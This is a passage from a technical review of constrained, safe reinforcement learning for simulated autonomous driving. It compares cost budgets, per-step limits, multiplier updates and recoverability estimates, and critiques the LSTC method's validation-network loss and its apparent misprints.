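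The policy's objective also includes a quadratic penalty, ρF(s)²/2, in states where the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The effective penalty weight in such a state is λ(s) + ρF(s), so it responds immediately to the current excess, like the proportional term of Stooke and colleagues. The learner uses the higher of two cost estimates to avoid underestimating danger. It updates the multiplier network once every 200 policy updates and gradually raises ρ, up to a maximum of 5, while the average violation is too large.

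Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy that training approaches in the limit is feasible and optimal. The proof assumes exact networks, an exactly optimal policy at each update, and a predicted cost that is convex in the policy. The last assumption can easily fail in driving. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but a policy that averages the two steering angles drives straight into it.

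The theory also uses a limit of zero. Predicted costs cannot be negative, so with this limit the target would never be below the current multiplier, and penalties could only grow. The experiments relax the limit to 0.1 to prevent overly cautious policies.

The experiments cover eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym with simulated robots and no traffic, with five runs per method. The new method had the best overall balance of return and cost. Zhang and colleagues compare its training curves with those of feasible actor-critic in detail on two tasks, and in both the new method oscillated less and had fewer violations during training. When they returned to adjusting the weights directly, the oscillations increased.

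In a task where a robot avoids obstacles on its way to a target, the area of high learned multipliers around each obstacle grows with the robot's speed, as the braking distance does. A fixed time-to-collision threshold lacks this property. The multipliers of feasible actor-critic, by contrast, were high almost everywhere at high speed, which would not help a car decide when to brake.

### Limiting the largest cost in a drive

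*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids a separate multiplier for each state by limiting the largest cost of any step in a drive. If that cost is below the limit, so is the cost of every other step. However, critics predict sums of costs, so they can't directly predict this maximum.

Their solution is to add the largest cost so far, M, to the state and to record only the increases:

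D = max(C − M, 0)

where C is the cost of the current step. If the first four steps cost 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, which is the largest cost. A cost critic can therefore predict the total of future increases, as long as it receives M along with the ordinary state.

The policy update resembles constrained policy optimization. It maximizes the reward advantage within a trust region, but the constraint now reads

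J_D(πₖ) + E[A_D] + 2(H + 1)ε√(δ/2) ≤ w

J_D is the expected largest cost, A_D is the advantage computed from the increases, H is the number of steps in an episode, w is the limit, and ε is the largest average value of A_D in any state. The last term on the left is a safety margin for error in the estimate. If an update satisfies the condition exactly, the new policy's expected largest cost is at most w, so in theory the guarantee covers the policies during training as well as the final one.

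Two things weaken it. For a drive of 300 steps with δ = 0.01, the margin is about 43ε, so even an ε of 0.001 makes it more than four times a limit of 0.01. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations, so, like constrained policy optimization, it sometimes finds no update that satisfies the condition. Still, on one simple robot task, the estimated bound was within about 0.001 of the true value for most of training, when the true value lay between 0.01 and 0.05.

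The meaning of the limit w depends on how the cost is defined. If a step has a cost of 1 when there is a collision and 0 otherwise, the largest cost on a drive is 1 if there is at least one collision and 0 if there are none. The expected largest cost is then the share of drives with a collision, so w = 0.01 permits collisions on up to 1 per cent of drives, however many steps of contact each involves. If the cost also measures severity, the expected largest cost can be low even when a few drives are very bad, as can the expected total cost.

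Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars, with every cost limit set to zero. After training, its costs were close to zero in most of the tasks they describe, while those of constrained policy optimization, a multiplier method and a version of feasible actor-critic were not. The exception was a humanoid robot, for which the method had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because the robot's detours around hazards took longer. The result also depended on how the cost critic learned. The critic learns from increases in the maximum cost so far, which are all zero once the largest cost has occurred, so most of its training examples are zeros. With a simulated drone, costs came close to zero only when the learner discarded some of these zeros.

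A limit on an expected maximum still permits violations, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their successor method, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, also limits the spread. It takes the same augmented state and requires

mean + k × variance ≤ w

for the largest cost in an episode, where the designer chooses k. The update again uses a trust region, now with upper bounds on both the mean and the variance. The largest cost then stays within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have.

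The proof needs no model of the environment, but the designer must know ψ to choose k. With ψ = 0.01, k = 10 guarantees a probability of only 50 per cent, while k = 100 guarantees 99 per cent. If some policy always has the same largest cost, ψ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee, even if that policy is perfectly safe.

The variance also adds little when the cost only records whether a collision occurred. If a share p of drives has a collision, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so for rare collisions the condition is just a stricter limit on p. The variance adds information when the cost measures degree, such as how far the car enters another vehicle's safety zone. Zhao, Li and colleagues report high rewards and fewer violations than existing methods, again on simulated robots.

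### Measuring recoverability in city driving

Guan and Li estimate recoverability on driving data, using an existing neural driving policy that they leave unchanged. One network estimates whether the car will stay safe if this policy continues to drive. They train it on simulated drives, labeling every state in a drive safe if the drive ends without a collision or a departure from the drivable area. Otherwise, they label every state up to the first failure unsafe. A second network estimates whether correcting the policy's planned path could bring the car back to a state that the original policy can handle. The correction applies only while the first network predicts danger and the second predicts that a return is possible.

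Guan and Li use "recoverable" in a narrower sense than the one above. Their car must be able to return to the feasible set of a particular policy. In a simple motorway scenario with a slip road and roadworks, some positions on the slip road were safe under other policies but did not allow a return to that set, so they are recoverable only in the broader sense.

One case from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city drives for use in simulation, shows how early a danger can be detected. The car slowed for a red light, another vehicle pulled out from the side, and the two collided at 14.1 seconds. The first network's estimate had fallen below the danger threshold at 9.0 seconds, about five seconds before the impact. With three short interventions, the corrected policy avoided the collision by accelerating, a response that a rule based on braking distance would never produce. Without either of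 the first two interventions, the car crashed. However, the other vehicle followed its recorded path, so it could not react to the faster car. The safety measure also ignored traffic lights, so avoiding the collision does not show that the car drove legally.

The main test used 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy had a collision or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, Guan and Li retrained the whole policy with reinforcement learning on the same unsafe training scenarios.

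| | Corrected policy | Fully retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios made safe (of 244) | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe (of 1,464) | 13 (0.9%) | 593 (40.5%) |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 140 | 726 |

The corrected policy reduced the number of unsafe scenarios by 43 per cent overall, slightly less than the 48 per cent that Guan and Li report for originally unsafe scenarios. It intervened in about 6 per cent of the originally safe scenarios and 83 per cent of the unsafe ones. The retrained policy fixed nearly as many failures but caused far more new ones, although both methods learned from the same scenarios.

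The proof guarantees safety if the car's next state is perfectly predictable, both estimates are exact, and every disturbance leaves the car in a state that the original policy can handle or from which the car can return to such a state. The 127 scenarios that stayed unsafe may include some where no correction could have kept the car safe and others where the networks were wrong, and the results do not separate the two. The results also cover only the finished policy. The correction network learned by trial and error in scenarios where the original policy had failed, and Guan and Li do not report how many crashes occurred during this training.

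## When the two limits agree, overlap or conflict

A designer who combines a budget with a per-step limit needs to know whether the two require different things. Suppose both apply to collisions, with a cost of 1 for each step of contact and 0 otherwise. If no step has a collision, the total cost is zero and the car meets any budget. But meeting the budget guarantees that no step has a collision only if the budget is zero, because any positive budget allows some crashes.

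If the two limits count different events, meeting one may not guarantee meeting the other. A car that always keeps 2 metres from other road users also meets a budget for collisions with them. But another car could meet the same budget while passing cyclists at 1 metre, and the distance limit does not restrict how often a car runs red lights.

### What a budget implies about a single drive

For undiscounted 0/1 costs, the share of unsafe drives cannot exceed the mean cost. With N for the number of violations in a drive,

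P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ b

Conversely, limiting the probability of an unsafe drive to b does not keep the expected cost below b. If one drive in 100 includes a 50-step scrape along a barrier, the probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected cost is 0.5. To meet a budget of 0.01, the policy would have to reduce such drives to one in 5,000 or make the scrapes much shorter.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the return that can be lost to this extra strictness. Let δ be the permitted probability of an unsafe drive, T + 1 the number of steps, and λ the optimal multiplier per unsafe step. Replacing the probability limit with a budget of δ lowers the best return by at most λδT. This bound can be very loose. In the earlier example of a fast and a cautious policy, λ is 400, so for δ = 0.01 and 300 steps the bound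 is about 1,200 points, but the true loss is zero if each crash ends the drive after one unsafe step.

With discounting, the bound on the probability of a violation by step T loosens to b/γᵀ. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) guarantees safety up to a chosen time T only if some policy has a violation probability of at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ. For γ = 0.99, T = 300 and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.000005.

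A budget can also express a permission that a fixed per-step limit cannot. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) gives the example of a video game in which the player can survive a certain number of attacks, which nobody can assign to particular moments in advance. Similarly, a designer might allow a car to cross the lane marking for a total of three seconds per drive to pass parked vans, without knowing where the vans will be.

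### How many drives it takes to confirm a low rate

Suppose a finished policy has a probability p of an unsafe drive, and drives are independent. It completes n drives without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs enough drives that a policy with p = 0.001 would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

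At five minutes per drive, these roughly 3,000 drives take 250 hours. The tester needs about 4,740 drives in total if one violation occurs, and about 6,300 if two occur. Even a policy with a true violation rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by completing 3,000 drives without a violation.

Confirming safety during training is even harder because each update produces a new policy, and drives under earlier policies are not direct evidence about the new one. A batch of 100 drives without a violation supports only the claim that the violation rate is below 3 per cent.

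The test also bounds expected cost only loosely. If an unsafe drive can have up to 300 steps of contact, 3,000 clean drives support only the claim that expected cost is below 0.3. No number of clean drives can establish that the violation rate is exactly zero, so verifying a per-step limit that allows no violations requires a proof or a reliable model of the car and traffic.

### A per-step limit written as a budget of zero

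Sun and colleagues note that a designer can rewrite a per-step limit as a cumulative one. Each step that violates the limit gets a cost of 1, every other step gets 0, and the total must be at most zero. Since no cost is negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equivalence for limits that must hold with probability one. The equivalence also holds with discounting, because every later violation still has a positive weight. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the discounted future cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy stays safe from then on.

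An ordinary multiplier could then, in principle, enforce both kinds of limit. But the theory behind multipliers usually assumes *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to have an expected cost below the budget by a positive margin ξ. If π̄ is such a policy and J* is the best return within the budget, *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives the bound

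λ* ≤ (J* − J(π̄))/ξ

for the optimal multiplier λ*. In the two-policy example, the cautious policy returns 80 and leaves a margin of 0.01, while the best mixture returns 84. The bound is 4/0.01 = 400, exactly the value at which the two policies tie.

*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls Slater's condition mild in practice because designers usually know of a strictly feasible policy. If the collision budget is positive, staying parked may be such a policy. If the budget is zero, even staying parked leaves no margin, because expected cost cannot be negative, and the bound that relies on Slater's condition no longer holds.

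Whether the multiplier must grow without limit depends on how much return the car gains from the first small amount of risk. In the two-policy example, any λ above 400 is enough to meet even a budget of zero. Suppose instead that the best possible return with c expected collisions is 80 + 100√c. For a given λ, the learner does best with c = (50/λ)². A budget of 0.01 then requires λ = 500, a budget of 0.0001 requires λ = 5,000, and no finite λ brings c to zero.

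With a limit of zero, the usual update can also never lower λ, as with the multiplier network of Zhang and colleagues. Even collisions caused by random exploration therefore raise the penalty permanently. At λ = 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the predicted cost counts as much as 10 points of return.

Adding an ordinary budget does not restore the bound. For problems with several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) bounds the largest multiplier by a quantity inversely proportional to a margin. Each policy has a smallest margin across all the limits, and the bound uses the largest of these values. A single limit of zero makes that value zero, so the bound no longer applies to either multiplier.

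He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, show the practical difficulty on Safety Gym. With a cost limit of 0.5, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO with a multiplier both brought the mean cost down to 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still had violations after training had converged. He and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **A negative limit.** CPO stopped violating the constraint at a limit of −1, but its reward fell substantially. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO only takes steps that reduce cost. The multiplier method behaved much as it did with a limit of zero.
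- **A cost for approaching a hazard.** Every step towards the nearest hazard had a cost, even if the robot was still far away. PPO with a multiplier came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward, while CPO reached zero violations quickly but lost reward.
- **An automatic search for an extra cost function.** An evolutionary algorithm tested 50 small neural networks per generation and kept the best 10 per cent. The resulting policies had no violations and earned rewards comparable to those of the original methods.

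The search produces many unsafe training episodes because it trains a policy with each of the two algorithms for every candidate, which takes 100 training runs per generation. The reported zero applies only to the converged policies.

### When one limit makes the other redundant

At the optimum of a problem with a finite multiplier and no duality gap, the multiplier and the unused budget satisfy

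λ(J_C − b) = 0

Under this rule, *complementary slackness*, either the policy uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove the same rule for each state separately.

Suppose the policy with the highest return has 0.05 expected collisions per drive and the budget is 0.01. If a per-step limit ensures that the car always moves from one recoverable state to another, no collisions occur. The budget then has no effect, and its multiplier is zero.

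A five-step look-ahead window is less protective, because at 20 m/s the car may detect a stopped vehicle far too late to brake. If the window leaves 0.02 expected collisions per drive, the policy must eliminate at least half of them to meet the budget, and the budget's multiplier is normally positive. If the window leaves only 0.005, the multiplier is zero even though the car still crashes on one drive in 200. A zero multiplier therefore shows that the budget is not restricting the policy, which may still be unsafe.

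The budget can also make the per-step limit redundant. By definition, this happens when the budget is zero for the events that the per-step limit forbids. It may also happen when a strict collision budget leads the policy to keep larger gaps than the per-step limit requires.

A limit that is redundant for the finished policy may still matter during training. If only a penalty enforces the per-step limit, early policies will violate it, and the budget adds another penalty for the resulting crashes. The budget also counts collisions that the recoverability model did not predict, such as when a neighbouring car swerves. However, the budget can influence the policy only after such collisions have occurred in training or the cost critic has learned to predict them.

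### Leaving the lane and standing still

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a stopped vehicle, and can no longer brake in time, but the hard shoulder is free. The per-step limit forbids crossing the lane marking, and the budget allows an average of 0.01 collisions per drive. If this situation occurs on one drive in 200 and the car never crashes otherwise, a policy of staying in the lane and crashing every time averages 0.005 collisions per drive. That policy meets both limits, while swerving onto the shoulder is safer but violates the per-step limit. If a second per-step limit forbids collisions, no action satisfies both per-step limits, and the penalties for violating them can keep growing without settling which action the car should take.

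One remedy is to rank the requirements. Training first minimizes collisions, then minimizes lane departures among the policies with the fewest collisions, and only then maximizes reward. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly ranks safety above reward. In states where a violation is unavoidable, its policy minimizes the total discounted cost and returns to a safe state if it can.

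Strict ranking ignores the size of the trade-off. A car would drive across a grass verge to reduce the probability of a collision by one in a million. Learned predictions are also too inaccurate to detect such a small difference, so the designer has to decide when two policies count as equally safe. The rule for unavoidable violations also depends on correctly identifying the states where a violation is unavoidable.

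A *slack variable* allows a proportionate response. The designer lets the car cross the marking by s metres but subtracts Ms from the reward. If M is 50 points per metre, crossing by 2 metres loses the car 100 points, which is worthwhile to avoid a crash with a 1,000-point penalty but not a pothole with a 20-point penalty. However, M is another weight that the designer must choose before training, and if it is too low, the car crosses the marking to cut corners. Zhang and colleagues' slack variable instead measures the unused margin below a limit and permits no violation.

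A car that never leaves its parking space can satisfy both limits. Only the reward favors moving, and with a large multiplier λ, the safety penalty can outweigh it. At λ = 1,000, an increase of 0.0021 in expected collisions cancels MetaDrive's reward for one step at 20 m/s. Strict ranking makes the problem worse if every journey has some risk, because the safest policy is then to stay parked.

The designer can add a minimum for progress, such as arrival on 95 per cent of drives. This rules out the parked car, but that was the policy that most easily met the collision budget with a margin. The bound on the multiplier may therefore become looser, or there may be no policy that satisfies all the limits. A requirement to make progress on every drive would conflict with waiting safely at a blocked road. Slack on the arrival time would let the car wait, but the designer must again set the penalty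 for using it.

### Penalties that interfere during training

Even if some policy satisfies both limits, their penalties can make it hard to find. If the budget and the per-step limit count the same crashes, each crash raises two multipliers. In the two-policy example with K = 1,000 and both thresholds at 0.01, each batch of fast driving raises each multiplier by 40. Their sum reaches 400 after five batches instead of ten, as if the designer had doubled K. Only this sum affects the policy, so training can split the 400 between them in any way. This undermines Kushwaha and colleagues' interpretation of a multiplier as the penalty for violating its own constraint. To avoid the double penalty, the designer can count collisions in the budget and dangerously small gaps in the per-step limit. Compliance with one limit is then weaker evidence of compliance with the other.

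The two limits also use different units, which can make one multiplier grow much faster than the other. Suppose a policy exceeds its budget by 0.04 collisions per drive, and its shortfalls in following distance add up to 60 metres. With K = 1,000 for both, the collision multiplier rises by 40 and the distance multiplier by 60,000. Dividing the excesses by typical values, such as 0.01 collisions and 20 metres, reduces them to the similar figures of 4 and 3. But those values determine the relative importance of the two limits, and a designer cannot divide an excess by its limit if the limit is zero. Scaling by a running average avoids choosing the values by hand, but the penalty can jump after a rare collision.

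The multipliers may also adapt at different speeds, because a per-step limit provides a measurement at every step while a budget provides one total per drive. If the per-step multiplier reacts first, the car becomes cautious, its collision cost falls below the budget, and the budget's multiplier falls. When the per-step penalty later relaxes, the budget's multiplier may be too low to prevent crashes. Separate time scales can reduce this interaction, with the policy changing fastest, the per-step multiplier more slowly and the budget's multiplier slowest.

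The disadvantage of updating λ infrequently is a longer period of weak protection. In the two-policy example, λ needs ten increases to reach 400. At one increase every 200 policy updates, the interval Zhang and colleagues use for their multiplier network, this would take 2,000 policy updates. Their quadratic penalty responds to violations in the meantime, but it adds another coefficient to tune.

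Finally, the gradients of the two costs can point in opposing directions. For example, in a policy with two adjustable numbers, the direction u = (1, 0) might reduce collisions fastest, while v = (−0.8, 0.6) reduces lane departures fastest. With multipliers of 1 for collisions and 3 for lane departures, the combined update is u + 3v = (−1.4, 1.8). Its component along u is negative, so a small step in this direction increases collisions.

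*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) notes that multipliers change the weights of such gradients but do not explicitly resolve the conflict between their directions. It describes several methods that do, including PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. In the example, PCGrad changes the two weighted gradients to (0.36, 0.48) and (0, 1.8). Their sum, (0.36, 2.28), has positive components along both u and v, so a small step reduces both costs. Another method, GradS, specifically addresses conflicts between several safety constraints.

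Most of the recent work concerns conflicts between reward and cost. Fan and colleagues define a conflict as a case where the update that raises the reward also raises the cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which learns from recorded data, corrects the reward and cost gradients only when the cost is near its limit. It improves the reward when the cost is well below the limit and reduces the cost when it is well above. *KFCPO* (2025) blends the two gradients, but acknowledges that the result can still point slightly against the cost gradient. The rule that Li, Kooij and Spaan use in COX-Q may find no acceptable change to an action if the two gradients lie on the same line.

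Sun and colleagues instead require every update to reduce each constraint violation at a set rate. They say such an update always exists if there are no more constraints than policy parameters. This is true if the gradients are linearly independent, but if two violated constraints have exactly opposite gradients, no update can reduce both violations. Even when such an update exists, it may lower the reward.

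All these corrections need a separate gradient estimate for each cost, and rare collisions make those estimates unreliable. In a batch without a collision, the estimated collision gradient depends entirely on the cost critic's predictions, so an error in those predictions can make the method correct a nonexistent conflict or miss a real one.

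## Two penalties in one objective: the long and short-term constraints method

Hu and colleagues put both kinds of limit into one learning objective. Their method, long and short-term constraints (LSTC), trains a simulated car in MetaDrive with a modified PPO. Two penalties, each with its own Lagrange multiplier, reduce the credit an action receives. One depends on the expected cost over the rest of the drive, and the other on whether the car enters an unsafe state within five steps.

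The method is meant to improve safety during both training and deployment. In the first version of their manuscript, from March 2024, Hu and colleagues wrote that it "ensures the safety of the agent" in both phases, but they changed "ensures" to "enhances" in the September 2024 revision. "Enhances" is more accurate, because neither penalty can stop the car from carrying out a dangerous action.

### Rule-safe states and the five-step window

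The short-term limit starts from hand-set rules about speed, time to collision and heading. Hu and colleagues call a state that passes these checks "feasible" and say it carries no risk. "Rule-safe" is more accurate, because a state can pass the checks and still lead inevitably to a crash. In the earlier example of a car 30 metres behind a stopped vehicle, the time to collision falls from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 second over five steps at constant speed. With a threshold of 0.9 seconds, every state in that window is rule-safe, although the crash is already unavoidable. The checks can also reject a safe state, such as a car driving slightly above the speed limit on an empty road.

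For these rules, Hu and colleagues refer to *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023), in which Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained a different kind of safety network. Hu and colleagues do not give the thresholds.

The window consists of the current state and the next five, and all six must be rule-safe. Because this requirement applies at every step of the drive, a policy that satisfies it exactly keeps every state rule-safe. The same would be true if the window were one step long or twenty.

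The length of the window determines which actions receive the penalty. Suppose the car fails the check only at step 100. The windows that start at steps 95 to 100 contain the failure, so the penalty applies to the actions at those six steps. The first five actions could have contributed to the failure, but the action at step 100 came too late to prevent it. An action at step 90 receives no short-term penalty, even if it caused the failure. Five steps may be too few at high speed, and Hu and colleagues leave a window that adapts to the scenario for future work.

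### The cost critic and the validation network

The long-term limit works as in the ordinary multiplier method, with a cost of 1 when the car hits something or leaves its lane. It can penalize an action whose consequences come after the five-step window. The cost critic takes 49 numbers describing the current state: 30 laser distances, nine values for the car's motion and position, and ten for the checkpoints on its route.

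For the short-term limit, Hu and colleagues train a *validation network*, B, which takes in a trajectory τ of successive states and puts out one number. The intended meaning is:

- B(τ) ≤ 0 if every state in the trajectory is rule-safe;
- B(τ) > 0 if at least one is not.

The algorithm has no model to predict the next five states, so the car must drive those steps before the network can score the recorded trajectory. By then, the program can apply the rules to the same states and get the exact answer. The network would be useful if it gave a graded warning, such as a higher score for a faster approach, but it is trained only to reproduce the rules' yes-or-no result.

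### The combined advantage

With λ_L for the long-term multiplier and λ_S for the short-term one, the learner maximizes

J(π) − λ_L(J_C(π) − b) − λ_S B(τ)

The program cannot adjust the policy by differentiating B directly, because the recorded trajectory is already fixed. Hu and colleagues therefore multiply B by PPO's probability ratio ρ. This lets all three terms enter the clipped PPO objective as a single combined advantage:

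A − λ_L A_C − λ_S B

Here A is the reward advantage and A_C is the cost advantage. The budget b does not appear because it does not depend on the policy, so it affects learning only by changing λ_L. Unlike Stooke and colleagues, Hu and colleagues do not divide the result by a factor that grows with the multipliers.

Each round of training has five stages:

1. The current policy drives a number of episodes, and the program stores the steps.
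2. The program updates the two multipliers.
3. It trains the validation network on the stored trajectories.
4. It updates the policy with the combined advantage.
5. It trains the reward critic and the cost critic.

In the first round, the program thus updates λ_S with scores from a validation network that has not learned anything yet.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the car is closing on a slower vehicle and holds its speed. This gains distance, so the reward advantage is 0.8. It also makes a long scrape more likely than the cost critic expected, so the cost advantage is 2. The car then enters a rule-unsafe state within five steps, and the validation network gives the trajectory a score of 0.5. These three values are illustrative, but the starting multipliers are those of Hu and colleagues, 0.1 for the long-term limit and 0.5 for the short-term one. The combined advantage is

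0.8 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.35

Both penalties count against the action, but the sum is positive, so PPO makes the action more probable even though the car's validation network has marked it as unsafe.

The short-term multiplier rises for as long as the violations continue. If λ_L stays at 0.1, the two penalties outweigh the reward advantage only when

0.5 λ_S > 0.8 − 0.2, so λ_S > 1.2

At a learning rate of 0.01, a score of 0.5 adds 0.005 to λ_S at each update, so λ_S takes 140 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1.2. Hu and colleagues report a batch size of 20,000 steps. If the program updates the multipliers once per batch, 140 updates take 2.8 million steps, or 28 per cent of the 10 million steps in their training. At ten steps a second, that is about 78 hours of simulated driving. They report that the reward levelled off after about 1.5 million steps.

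A smaller score makes the delay much longer. If B is 0.1 instead of 0.5, λ_S must reach 6. At 0.001 per update, this takes 5,500 updates, but training has only 500 batches.

The long-term multiplier may act sooner. With λ_S fixed at 0.5, the combined advantage turns negative once λ_L exceeds 0.275. If the mean cost exceeds the budget by 1 and the learning rate for λ_L is 0.025, λ_L passes that value in about seven updates. The long-term limit could then cause most of the correction, even though the short-term limit is supposed to protect the car while it learns.

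Even a very large λ_S would not prevent an unsafe action the first time. The car carries out the action, the program scores the result, and only the probability of similar actions in later drives changes. Hu and colleagues say that safety checkers inspired their validation network. In SafeDAgger, one of the systems they cite, a safety policy predicts whether the main policy's decision is safe, and a reference policy takes over if it is not. The validation network imposes its short-term limit through a learned penalty and cannot hand control to another policy.

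### What the validation loss teaches

To train the validation network, Hu and colleagues minimize the sum of two averages:

mean of max(B, 0) over safe trajectories + mean of max(−B, 0) over unsafe trajectories

The first term penalizes positive scores for safe trajectories, and the second penalizes negative scores for unsafe ones. Neither term can be negative, so the best possible total is zero.

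A network that outputs zero for every trajectory achieves this total, but it has learned nothing about danger and violates the requirement that unsafe trajectories score above zero. In the combined advantage, λ_S × 0 = 0, so the short-term constraint has no effect, however large its multiplier is.

The loss can even push an imperfect network towards this solution. Suppose the network gives a score of 1 to every unsafe trajectory and, by mistake, to 5 per cent of the safe ones, and a score of −1 to the rest. Its loss is 0.05. Halving all the scores reduces the loss to 0.025 but corrects none of the mistakes. Multiplying B by a positive factor multiplies the loss by the same factor, so shrinking the scores reduces the loss whenever the network misclassifies any trajectory.

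Once it does so, the loss is zero at any scale, so scores of ±0.01 and ±10 are equally good. But with λ_S = 0.5, scores of ±0.01 reduce the advantage of an unsafe action by 0.005, while scores of ±10 reduce it by 5. The scale also determines how quickly λ_S rises, so two training runs with identical settings could enforce the short-term limit with very different strength.

Hu and colleagues do not report B's scores, so it is unclear whether B collapsed in the experiments. They do report that a high share of the states the car visited became rule-safe, which a working validation network could explain. The long-term penalty may have contributed too, because a car that avoids collisions also tends to avoid short times to collision.

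Adding a margin would remove the zero solution. For example, the loss could use max(1 + B, 0) for safe trajectories and max(1 − B, 0) for unsafe ones. An output of zero everywhere would then have a loss of 2, and the loss would reach zero only if safe trajectories scored −1 or lower and unsafe ones 1 or higher. But the margin would not make the penalty a hard constraint. In the worked example, a score of 1 gives a combined advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = +0.1, so PPO would still reinforce the action.

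### How the loss differs from a barrier certificate

The validation network resembles a *barrier certificate*, a function from control theory that separates safe from unsafe states. A barrier certificate usually has to meet three conditions: it has one sign on the states where the system may start, it has the other sign on unsafe states, and it satisfies *invariance*, which means the system cannot cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. If all three hold, a system that starts on the safe side stays there indefinitely.

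B has no invariance condition, so a score below zero means that the car was rule-safe for five steps but does not show whether it will be on the sixth. Yang and colleagues include the condition in their loss and extend it from one step to several. They also learn from recorded drives without a model of the car and weight the constraint by the same kind of probability ratio, so the methods differ in the conditions the loss imposes on the network.

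Other certificate methods use a loss for which a value of zero has a definite meaning. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has one loss term for each of three conditions, and the total is zero exactly when the network satisfies all three. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) also starts from a loss whose zero indicates a valid certificate. Computing that loss would require a search for the worst case over whole sets of states, which may take too much computation for a large network, so the practical version uses samples. A loss of zero on the samples does not guarantee a valid certificate, so the method needs a separate verification step. Adding a margin to Hu and colleagues' loss would likewise make the scores more meaningful on the recorded trajectories, but it would not show that the scores are correct in new traffic.

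### Bonuses for safe trajectories

The combined advantage subtracts λ_S B, so a negative score increases the credit for an action. Suppose an action has a reward advantage of −0.1, a cost advantage of zero and a score of −0.5. With λ_S = 0.5, the combined advantage is −0.1 + 0.25 = +0.15, so PPO reinforces an action that was worse than average and no safer than required. If violations elsewhere raise λ_S to 1.2, the bonus from the score grows from 0.25 to 0.6.

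Part of this effect cancels out because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one, so PPO cannot make all of them more probable. If every action in a state has a score of −0.5, the equal bonuses have no effect on average, apart from the effects of clipping. But if one rule-safe action scores −0.1 and another −2, the policy shifts towards the second. This shift has no basis in the loss, which is zero for both actions because both scores are correct.

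For the same reason, equal penalties are ineffective when every action is unsafe. If the car is already in a rule-unsafe state, every window that starts there contains a violation, whatever the car does next. If all these windows score 0.5, the car cannot learn from the short-term penalty to brake rather than accelerate. The scores would have to reflect how bad each outcome is, but the loss does not train the network to score severity.

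Replacing B with max(B, 0) in the policy's objective would remove the bonuses. But if the multiplier update also used max(B, 0), λ_S could never fall, as with any limit of zero.

### When the multipliers change

Hu and colleagues give two different rules for updating the multipliers. In their equations, each multiplier changes at every update according to the size of its constraint's excess, so it can fall as well as rise. In their pseudocode, each multiplier changes only after a violation. Their diagram's caption also describes the second rule, which suggests they chose it deliberately.

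Under that rule, the multipliers can rise but never fall. This prevents the swings of a single multiplier, because the penalty doesn't relax after a safe period. In the earlier example of a fast and a cautious policy, λ_L would pass 400 and stay above it, so the car would keep driving cautiously. Its return would be 80 instead of the 84 that the budget allows.

Chance violations would also raise the penalty permanently. Suppose a policy averages exactly the permitted 0.01 collisions per drive, and each batch contains 100 drives. Batches with two or more collisions raise λ_L, but batches with none no longer lower it. With the learning rate of 1,000 from the earlier example, λ_L rises by about 3.7 per batch on average, even though the policy meets its budget.

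The pseudocode also does not specify what counts as a short-term violation. The constraint applies to each trajectory, but a batch of thousands of trajectories shares one λ_S. If the program averages their scores, safe trajectories can offset unsafe ones. For example, if 90 per cent of trajectories score −0.2 and 10 per cent score 1, the mean is −0.08, which does not count as a violation. The short-term constraint then limits only an average, which is what Hu and colleagues wanted to improve on. If one unsafe trajectory is enough to count as a violation for the whole batch, nearly every batch early in training will raise λ_S.

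### Printing errors and missing settings

Other problems in the manuscript look like mistakes in the write-up. The objective contains the term −λ_S B, so its gradient with respect to λ_S is −B. The equations subtract this gradient, which raises the multiplier after a violation. With B = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, λ_S goes from 0.5 to 0.505. The pseudocode adds the gradient, which lowers λ_S to 0.495. After 100 such violations λ_S would reach zero, and further violations would turn the penalty into a reward. Hu and colleagues explain that violations increase the penalty, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The table lists the other likely errors.

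| As printed | Probable intention | Effect of following the printed version |
|---|---|---|
| The condition for updating λ_L names the short-term constraint | The long-term constraint | Exceeding the budget does not by itself change λ_L |
| The program adds the loss gradient when it trains B and both critics | It subtracts the gradient | The networks' errors grow |
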